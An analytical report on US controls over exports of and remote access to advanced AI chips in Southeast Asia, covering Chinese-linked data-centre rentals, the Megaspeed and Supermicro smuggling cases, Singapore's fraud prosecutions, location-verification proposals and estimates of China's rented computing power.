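The New York Times found that at least 29 of 85 large data centres (34 per cent) in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were developed by companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers, according to Faisal's summary. The newspaper used investment filings, trade records and industry research. It also found that American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with such links by the end of September 2026, and noted that this funding was legal.

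Judging by the wording, the count seems to depend on which company built each data centre. If a builder has one Chinese customer in Johor, its data centre in Bangkok could be counted even if no Chinese company uses it. The count also covers data centres rather than chips, so a site that hosts TikTok videos on ordinary servers counts the same as one full of Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates from known owners and tenants that Chinese companies own or use 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in the same four countries. The share would rise to 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The range is wide because operators don't have to publish their tenants' names. The close match between her estimate and the New York Times figure is weak support for either, both because of this uncertainty and because the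 New York Times figure is a share of buildings rather than capacity.

Lenders face the same uncertainty. In KrASIA's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated*, Vivian Wong, an analyst at the research firm DC Byte, says banks worried that a site they financed might turn out to serve Chinese end users who then couldn't get advanced chips. The article also identifies ByteDance as a major tenant of both DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, a company that the American investment firm Bain Capital helped to establish. According to Faisal, Bridge opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022.

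Trade records can show a surge of equipment arriving but not who will use it. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese government figures in Huang and Lin's report. Some of the shipments may have been for American cloud companies, and the total includes processors other than controlled AI chips.

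Nvidia's sales figures are even less useful, because most of what it bills to Singapore goes elsewhere. To connect a shipment to a Chinese user, an investigator also needs the rental contract or someone who has seen it. Even a contract may not be enough, because the tenant can change after the servers arrive. In early 2025, a Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers at a Malaysian data centre, which had originally meant them for an American cloud company.

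### The same deals under today's rules

The table compares the reported deals with the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. It counts every Blackwell chip as a B200. Some may be B300s, which have a higher TPP, so the true totals could be larger.

| Tenant and place | Chips reported | Computing power compared with the threshold | Country licence for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
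| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | About 2,400, if each server held eight | 3.2 times with H100s, just below it with A100s | Yes |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 6.9 times | Yes |
| Tencent, Japan and Australia | Up to 15,000 | Up to 45 times | No |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | About 36,000, if the plan went ahead | 108 times | Yes |

All these deals except perhaps the first would now need a licence under section 744.24. If the developer's 300 servers contained older A100s, they would provide about 11.98 million TPP, so the data centre could serve the visiting engineers today without a licence.

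Indosat can continue to serve INF Tech until 17 February 2027, after which it needs a licence to provide more than the threshold. Four racks together are below the threshold and five are above it, so without a licence INF Tech could keep using only four of the 32 racks. It would lose seven-eighths of its computing power, and Indosat would have to find customers for the other 28 racks.

Using an intermediary will not take Datasection outside the rule, because the rule covers indirect access. Datasection's software could also count against it, because BIS counts linked data centres together. According to w.media, the software, called TAIZA, lets Datasection manage chips in several countries together. That alone may not be enough to link the sites, but it would be hard to argue that they were separate if TAIZA also moved work and data between them.

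Aolani is in the most difficult position if many of its racks did not arrive by 19 November. Aivres would need both a country licence for Malaysia and a licence for the Chinese tenant to ship the rest, except for deliveries that qualified for the 30-day grace period. ByteDance could request the recommender exemption for some of the chips, but not for any used to train a chatbot.

BIS reviews the data-centre licences case by case, so refusal is not certain for any of these tenants. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, Nvidia has told operators to keep Chinese customers to 49 per cent of the total. An operator that followed this instruction could still break the rule, which sets a fixed amount of computing power rather than a percentage. Forty-nine per cent of Indosat's chips would provide more than three times the threshold.

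### The rush for capacity in November 2026

On 12 November, a Reuters report that The Business Times (2026) carried as *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* cited three people who said that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure Nvidia-powered capacity abroad. The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to restrict remote access. Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), and he resigned the same day.

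A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve capacity, and other companies had contacted data centres about doing so. Smaller AI laboratories were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The sources would not name the cloud provider, and they mostly described discussions and enquiries rather than signed contracts. The report is good evidence that Chinese developers valued foreign capacity, but it does not show how much they obtained.

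BIS released its rule four days later. The 90-day period protects data centres that were already providing computing power before publication. A company that had reserved chips but not started using them would probably not benefit, since a reservation provides no computing power.

Some investors had tried to get ahead of regulators much earlier. In January 2025 Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to rent to customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. He told Huang and Lin that the fund's managers had persuaded him "that we should move fast before the rules tighten up".

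Once they did, the market weakened quickly. By 25 November the price of renting a B300 had fallen and Asian data centres were looking for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The chief executive of Liquid Compute said data centres with spare capacity were "trying to broker it into the US". The fall in prices suggests that Chinese tenants had accounted for a good deal of demand, but AI shares had also dropped sharply that month, and other customers may have been cutting back too.

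New supply slowed at the same time. *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets* (Wong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It also cites a Bloomberg report that banks had frozen billions of dollars in data-centre loans tied to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia told its local partners that the suspension was temporary, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). In late November, Nvidia also said that it would require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are. The software would help Nvidia detect a server moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but it would not show whether ByteDance was renting a server that stayed in Johor.

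## Smuggling, front companies and prosecutions

Smugglers usually make false statements about the chips' user or destination and deliver the chips without a required licence, though either act alone can be illegal. They have to hide the customer because an honest supplier that knew the truth would refuse the order. Indosat, by contrast, could tell its supplier that it planned to rent its servers to a Shanghai start-up.

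Suppose the cloud operator in Johor had ordered 125 servers, containing 1,000 H100s, in March 2025. It could lawfully have rented them to the Hangzhou company's Singapore subsidiary. But if it had falsely told the server builder that a Malaysian university would use them, that statement alone could have violated the EAR, which forbid false statements made in connection with an export, even when the buyer makes them to another company rather than to BIS. Sending the servers on to Shenzhen would have been an unlicensed reexport, even if the paperwork had been accurate.

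### Megaspeed's origins and its Nvidia orders

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed International, the Singapore cloud company. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Thairath Online reports that 7Road Holdings, a large Chinese gaming company, sold this Singapore subsidiary five months after the first US chip controls. The buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, who also uses the name Alice Huang. She is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

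Megaspeed's present owner, a Singapore company called Swiftdata, dates from October 2023, the month BIS announced the headquarters test. Alice Huang's eight months as Megaspeed's managing director reportedly ended at about the same time, and a Singaporean became a director of both companies. The timing may be a coincidence, but the test created a new reason to make Megaspeed look less Chinese.

Swiftdata's registered address reveals little about who runs it. In April, the company moved its registration to an address occupied by an interior design firm (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Many legitimate holding companies have no office of their own, so this is a reason to ask questions rather than evidence of smuggling.

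Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. The filings show that it spent only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024, which suggests that it financed most of the growth in another way, such as through supplier credit or customers' advance payments.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. More than half of the roughly 136,000 units were Blackwells. Crypto News Navigator reports that the company made most of its purchases within six weeks in spring 2025. Buyers had good reason to hurry then, because companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May. If each chip was at least as powerful as an H100, the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) was more than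 2.1 billion, 2.7 times what the rule would have allocated to Malaysia through individual licences over three years.

### Where the chips went

Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres and said it found no diversion. But Bloomberg's *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* reports that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw there. The missing chips could have gone to China, or they could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

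*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in The New York Times, reports that American inspectors found some of Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor. Those chips had not left Malaysia, but their storage is also a reason for suspicion, because a company that pays billions of dollars for processors usually wants to use them, and boxed servers are easy to ship elsewhere.

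Investigators also identified a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs near Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia chips. Engineers in those jobs might have been working on chips in China or logging in to chips in Malaysia. Such remote access was not in itself illegal. Malaysia's trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations.

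Three different accounts of Megaspeed have become mixed together in the press, and they have different legal consequences:

| Account of Megaspeed | Under US law before November 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| It sent restricted chips to China | Illegal without a licence | Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illicit transfers |
| Its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China when it bought the chips | Needed a licence from November 2023 | Nvidia considers it a Singaporean company |
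| It kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba | Generally lawful | Megaspeed calls its business lawful but has not answered specific allegations |

World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports Nvidia's view that Megaspeed was not Chinese. That view is defensible if Megaspeed's managers ran it from Singapore, but the Singaporean government's account makes that harder to believe.

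### Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. They suspected false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Huang had been Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers, and was not based in Singapore. She therefore still had control of the company after her post as managing director ended in 2023.

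On 24 June 2025 BIS carried out a voluntary inspection at Megaspeed, with Huang present. The Singaporean police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. According to the ministry, Singapore first learned of US interest in her or the company through this inspection.

The police then needed records from other countries, especially those of Supermicro, a Californian server maker. The ministry says Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and FBI brought little help. This is awkward for the US government, which has pressed Singapore to act against smuggling.

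In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. She left Singapore on 26 February. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

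### Jensen Huang's resignation

The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stood with Alice Huang at a bar in Taipei in June 2024 while he was entertaining large Asian customers.

He resigned on 12 November. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, and its shares fell 10 per cent before the market opened, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The New York Times had also reported an affair with an Nvidia executive who worked under him. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports.

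Nobody has publicly charged Alice Huang with spying, and Singapore did not investigate her for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it did not matter to him whether she was a spy. The Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that he wanted to know whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" with export controls.

Bessent's question is closer to the legal one, because Nvidia's liability depends on what it knew, or had reason to know, about the chips' users and destinations. An affair does not establish either, but investigators will want to know whether it gave Nvidia information about Megaspeed or made Nvidia's staff reluctant to question a customer.

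Megaspeed says Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and no longer has a role there. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate, and an American law firm will lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle the dispute over the missing chips if the lawyers check serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records and publish the result.

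### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore has gone further in another case, which Reuters describes as unrelated to Megaspeed. After an anonymous tip-off, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that companies in Singapore had bought from American suppliers and exported to Malaysia. They valued the transactions at about $390 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam said a few days after the charges that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

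The men are Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, executives of Aperia, a group of Singaporean companies, and Li Ming, a Chinese national. Alkhatib (2025) reports in *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* that all three were out on bail by May 2025. Li's bail was set at S$1 million. Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026.

Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese company Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. They also accuse Li of telling Supermicro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports both allegations. A firm that really did what Li described would be an ordinary cloud company, which shows how closely a front company can resemble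 a lawful rental business.

In July 2026 prosecutors charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies. Police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Berita Harian's *Jual cip Nvidia* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused one man of spending more than 137 million ringgit in criminal proceeds on a luxury bungalow.

Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, were charged on 13 November, according to Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). Shi faces 41 charges over 917 servers that the companies allegedly bought from Aperia International. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) puts the purchases between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about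 7,300.

Prosecutors say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Five people and six companies now face charges, and the public reports do not mention a verdict.

Fraud by false representation depends on what the accused told the suppliers, so prosecutors do not have to prove where the servers ended up and could win even if every server is still in Malaysia. That makes the case easier to bring than an American smuggling case, but a conviction would not by itself show that any chips reached China.

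### Prosecutions in the United States

American prosecutors usually have to connect the goods to China. Their largest known case involves three people associated with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, sets out the allegations.

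According to the indictment, unsealed in March 2026, Liaw and Chang had an unnamed Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and the buyer had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Supermicro's compliance team received false documents naming the buyer as the end user.

The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. At an illustrative $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would be about 10,000 chips. Fortune (2026) identifies the chips as H200s and B200s, and reports that Supermicro itself had broken export-control rules before.

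The defendants allegedly showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. Supermicro's own auditors saw replicas in August 2025, and the group prepared some of the same ones for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved to March 2027 because Supermicro received a grand-jury subpoena that might matter to his defence (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has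 cut ties with all three.

Less than a week after unsealing that indictment, the Justice Department charged a Chinese national and two Americans with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. The three had sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, according to the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026) dates the announcement to 25 March.

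The Justice Department had announced three other significant cases in 2025. The table puts all five together:

| Announced | Route | Goods | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Singapore and Malaysia | H100s and gaming processors | Two people charged |
| November 2025, Florida | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s exported; later shipments of H100s and H200s stopped | Four people charged |
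| December 2025, Texas | From the United States to China and Hong Kong, among other places | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | A company and its owner pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| March 2026, New York | Taiwan, then an unnamed company in Southeast Asia | Servers worth at least $510 million | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| March 2026 | Thailand | Chips worth millions of dollars | Three people charged |

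In the Florida case, the buyers allegedly used a property company that had never done any property business. Like Luxuriate Your Life, it existed only on paper and had no apparent need for a supercomputer.

These cases probably cover a small part of the trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to work out what share prosecutors have caught, but 400 A100s equals only 4% of the lowest estimate.

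### Penalties, blacklisting and remote access

BIS can fine companies without a criminal trial. Its large recent fines have mostly concerned technology other than AI chips. In July 2025, for example, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department over sales to a Chinese military university. BIS appears not to have announced a comparable fine for sending AI chips through a third country.

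BIS has used the Entity List more readily. In January 2025 it listed Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order at TSMC was linked to processors found in Huawei products. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. Two months later BIS added several Inspur subsidiaries, including one in Taiwan. Listing a company requires much less evidence than a conviction and takes effect immediately, but it has little effect on a front company whose owners can replace it in a week. BIS had not listed Megaspeed by December 2025.

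The United States has not punished anyone for remote access alone in any public case. Every case in the table involves chips that went to China or that prosecutors say were meant to go there, and Singapore's case concerns lies to suppliers. This is unsurprising because renting was generally lawful until 19 November 2026, and existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get licences. Penalties against those services for unlicensed remote access could therefore come in 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps much later, because export investigations often take years.

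### What sellers have to check

On 13 May 2025, the day it published its policy on AI training, BIS also issued guidance on diversion. It lists warning signs, known as red flags, that a buyer may be planning to send chips elsewhere. They include:

- a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began;
- a customer whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, the seller cannot establish;
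- a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run what it has ordered.

A seller can still go ahead with a sale after seeing a red flag, but it has to investigate first. If it cannot find an innocent explanation, it should hold the shipment or ask BIS. If it ships anyway, BIS can treat the ignored warning as evidence of knowledge, which is also the standard for whether a supplier needs a licence under section 744.24.

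The power check is useful because a site's electricity supply limits how many servers it can run, whatever the operator promises. The 125 servers in the Johor example would draw up to about 1.3 megawatts, before cooling. If the operator's electricity contract is for half a megawatt, it cannot be planning to run them all there. Megaspeed would have shown the first warning sign, since it had no revenue in 2023 and ordered an enormous number of chips soon afterwards. Hundreds of honest cloud companies that started during the AI boom would have shown it too, so a company's start date alone proves little.

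A signed statement from the end user is weaker protection because a smuggler will sign it. But it stops an honest buyer from misunderstanding the rules, and prosecutors can charge the signer if it is false, as in Singapore.

Sellers can also inspect servers in person, but they need to do more than count them. The Supermicro auditors saw what looked like the right number of servers in a warehouse. Switching on a random sample and reading the chips' electronic serial numbers would have exposed the replicas within minutes. The case also shows that a company's own executives may be deceiving its compliance staff, which a customer questionnaire does not guard against.

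### How many inspectors BIS has

BIS makes pre-licence checks abroad before it approves a shipment, and post-shipment verification visits, like the one at Megaspeed, after delivery. The country licences introduced in November 2026 give BIS many more buyers to check before the chips leave.

BIS needs staff to enforce the controls. CNAS found in 2025 that the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since raised its annual budget from $191 million to $235 million. The new budget has to cover the agency's work on every controlled product, and it is less than half the value of the servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks in the Supermicro case.

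BIS also depends on host governments to let its officers in. If a government prevents a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder, and can later add it to the Entity List. Megaspeed accepted its inspection voluntarily. Singapore's complaint about Supermicro shows that host governments need US cooperation too. A customs officer in Singapore can see a server leave for Malaysia, but needs the supplier's records in California to find out what the buyer promised and which serial numbers to look for.

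### Can chips report where they are?

If BIS cannot send more people to check on exported chips, technology that reports the chips' location might help. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location and require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill.

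One method uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the signed reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from there, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler who hides the chip's internet address still cannot make its reply arrive sooner.

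A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network could delay a reply from a chip in Johor by 17 milliseconds or more, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected for security cannot reply at all. If 1 per cent of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips failed the test for innocent reasons, someone would have to explain 1,360 failures. The method is also imprecise near borders. Part of southern China lies within 300 kilometres of Hanoi, so a reply to a trusted computer in Hanoi would have to be faster to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

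Smugglers could extract a chip's secret key and use it on an ordinary computer left behind in Johor to answer the checks in the chip's place. Extracting the key would take far more skill than relabelling a box, and they would have to do it for thousands of chips unless they found a flaw common to all of them. Older chips are a bigger practical problem, because their makers may not have designed them for such checks and may be able to add only software that an owner can tamper with.

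Customers may also object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians proposed tracking. A chip can send a signed reply without letting anyone control it or read its data, but foreign buyers would have to trust the manufacturer that it works this way.

Even with these limits, location checks would have been useful in the Supermicro case. A plastic replica has no key to sign a message with, so the warehouse would have failed the check however convincing the labels were. BIS could then have sent its few inspectors to the sites with missing chips.

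## Do the restrictions slow Chinese AI development?

Supporters of the restrictions want Chinese AI developers to stay behind American ones for as long as possible. Their argument depends on five premises:

1. Chinese developers are short of computing power.
2. American chips abroad are a large share of what they have.
3. The United States can enforce its rules in other countries.
4. Chinese companies have no adequate substitute.
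5. The gain is greater than the cost to American companies and partner countries.

The evidence for the first item on the list is good, but it gets weaker further down. The fifth item depends mostly on what one expects AI to become.

### Are Chinese developers short of computing power?

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China owns less than 5 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a reporter's tour of Chinese AI companies, concludes that shortages were holding them back and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese industry. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions when it neared the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs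 Through Its Chips*.

Brookings blames the chip shortage on limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Chinese companies would therefore have fewer chips than their American rivals even if BIS abolished every restriction.

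China can compensate for weaker AI chips by using more of them, but only up to a point, because each chip needs electricity, memory and a fast connection to the others, and China is also short of memory. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denies that China has a significant chip shortage. In a podcast interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he argued that China makes 60 per cent or more of the world's mainstream chips and could simply use four or ten times as many of them. But most mainstream chips go into cars and appliances and are useless for training a model.

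### What the gap between models can and cannot show

If Chinese developers are so short of chips, their models are surprisingly good. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models by public release date. It puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with published weights on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

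A gap of three months does not show whether the restrictions work, because nobody knows how large it would be without them. Chinese developers have rented chips, smuggled them and trained their models on American models' answers, so the gap reflects restrictions with major ways around them.

The comparison also mixes two differences, nationality and openness. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with published weights, was about six months behind in Raschka's calculation, twice as far behind as Kimi, even though no export control stops Amazon from buying chips. Skill, data and how much a company chooses to spend on one model evidently matter a great deal.

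Benchmarks also don't measure the most likely effect of the restrictions. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than a single training run. A developer can put most of its chips into one run and produce a model that competes with the best, but it then has too few left to serve the model's users or let its researchers test ideas for the next one. Moonshot's pause in subscriptions fits this account.

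The November 2026 rule cannot have affected the gap yet, because the models on sale in early December were trained before the rule took effect. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as controls on chips and distillation tighten. If it does, it will be hard to tell whether the chip controls or the distillation controls were responsible.

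### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

IAPS estimates that remote access could raise China's AI computing power by at least 60 per cent in 2026. The figure comes from King, who measured computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100.

King set a lower and an upper bound. The lower one, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is what Chinese companies rent according to press reports. IAPS calculates that this would add about 60 per cent to what China has, which implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without it. The upper bound is everything that Chinese companies could in principle rent:

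1. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s were sold or put into use from 2022 to 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates.
2. Without sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, about 16 million remain.
3. Without the chips that leading American AI developers use, about 11 million remain.
4. After a closer look at the smaller buyers, King puts the number available for rent at about 9 million.

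King thinks the truth is probably near the lower bound if the press reports are accurate, which is a big assumption. The four reported deals compared earlier, including ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, total about 124,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of 670,000. The rest must come from other reports, and reports often describe what companies intend to install. But journalists will have missed some deals, which is why IAPS writes "at least".

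ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a different method. It gives a range for each known cluster, adds a multiplier for undiscovered ones and runs a simulation that draws values from those ranges many times. The median estimate is 1,026,000 H100-equivalents of rented computing power, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that Oracle provides to ByteDance. The article also estimates the chips inside China at about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made by Chinese companies.

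According to Garcia Herrero, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a research organisation in Washington, estimates that rented computing power makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and may reach 32 per cent by 2027. The table gives both this share and the increase over what China already has, which is a larger percentage.

| Estimate | Rented, in H100-equivalents | Increase over what China has at home | Share of China's total |
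|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, based on King | 670,000 | 60% | 38% |
| ChinaTalk | 1,026,000 | 56% | 36% |
| IFP, for 2026 | Not given | 30% | 23% |

ChinaTalk counts one and a half times as many rented chips as King, but it finds that they increase China's supply by a slightly smaller percentage because it also counts more chips inside China. If King's 670,000 rented chips are compared with ChinaTalk's domestic figure, the increase falls from 60 to 37 per cent. The estimated increase therefore depends as much on smuggling and Huawei's output as on rentals.

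ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* worked backwards from what China's models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total. It warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Chinese officials and academics use much higher figures. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes an engineer at a Chinese state academy who puts China's share of the world's computing capacity at 21 per cent, compared with roughly an eighth in ChinaTalk's estimate. His figure covers computing capacity in general, which probably includes much more than advanced AI chips.

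The US government has not published a better number. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). BIS did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced the remote access rule in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

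Rented chips could also be less useful than the totals suggest, because they are spread over many sites and a company cannot easily use small clusters in several countries for one large training run. Delays on the connection to China seem to be a weaker reason for doubt, though ChinaTalk argues that they probably make the chips unsuitable for large-scale training. During training, the chips exchange results with each other inside the data centre, so a progress report that reaches Beijing a tenth of a second late does not slow the work. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives had a real problem getting their data there, but they came home with a trained model.

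The second premise is therefore probably true. Rented chips seem to provide between a quarter and two-fifths of Chinese companies' AI computing power, and a larger share of the newest kind. The November rule does not cover all of this rented computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

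### Can the United States enforce the rules abroad?

Trade statistics suggest that BIS has struggled to enforce even the older ban on shipping chips to China. China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. If a server is made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues found that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

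Much of that difference could be ordinary servers, which are legal and fall under the same customs code. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of a server full of AI chips. Legal H200 sales are an unlikely explanation, because BIS presumes it will deny licences for such reexports. Nanos and colleagues call smuggling "undeniable" and estimate at least $11 billion of it in 2026. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* more cautiously describes this pattern as consistent with smuggling.

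Rentals should be easier to police than smuggling, because a large data centre can't disappear as a smuggler can, and it needs to keep its bank and supplier. The first weeks of the November rule support this, since Nvidia, server makers and lenders all pulled back from Chinese tenants before BIS had penalised anyone.

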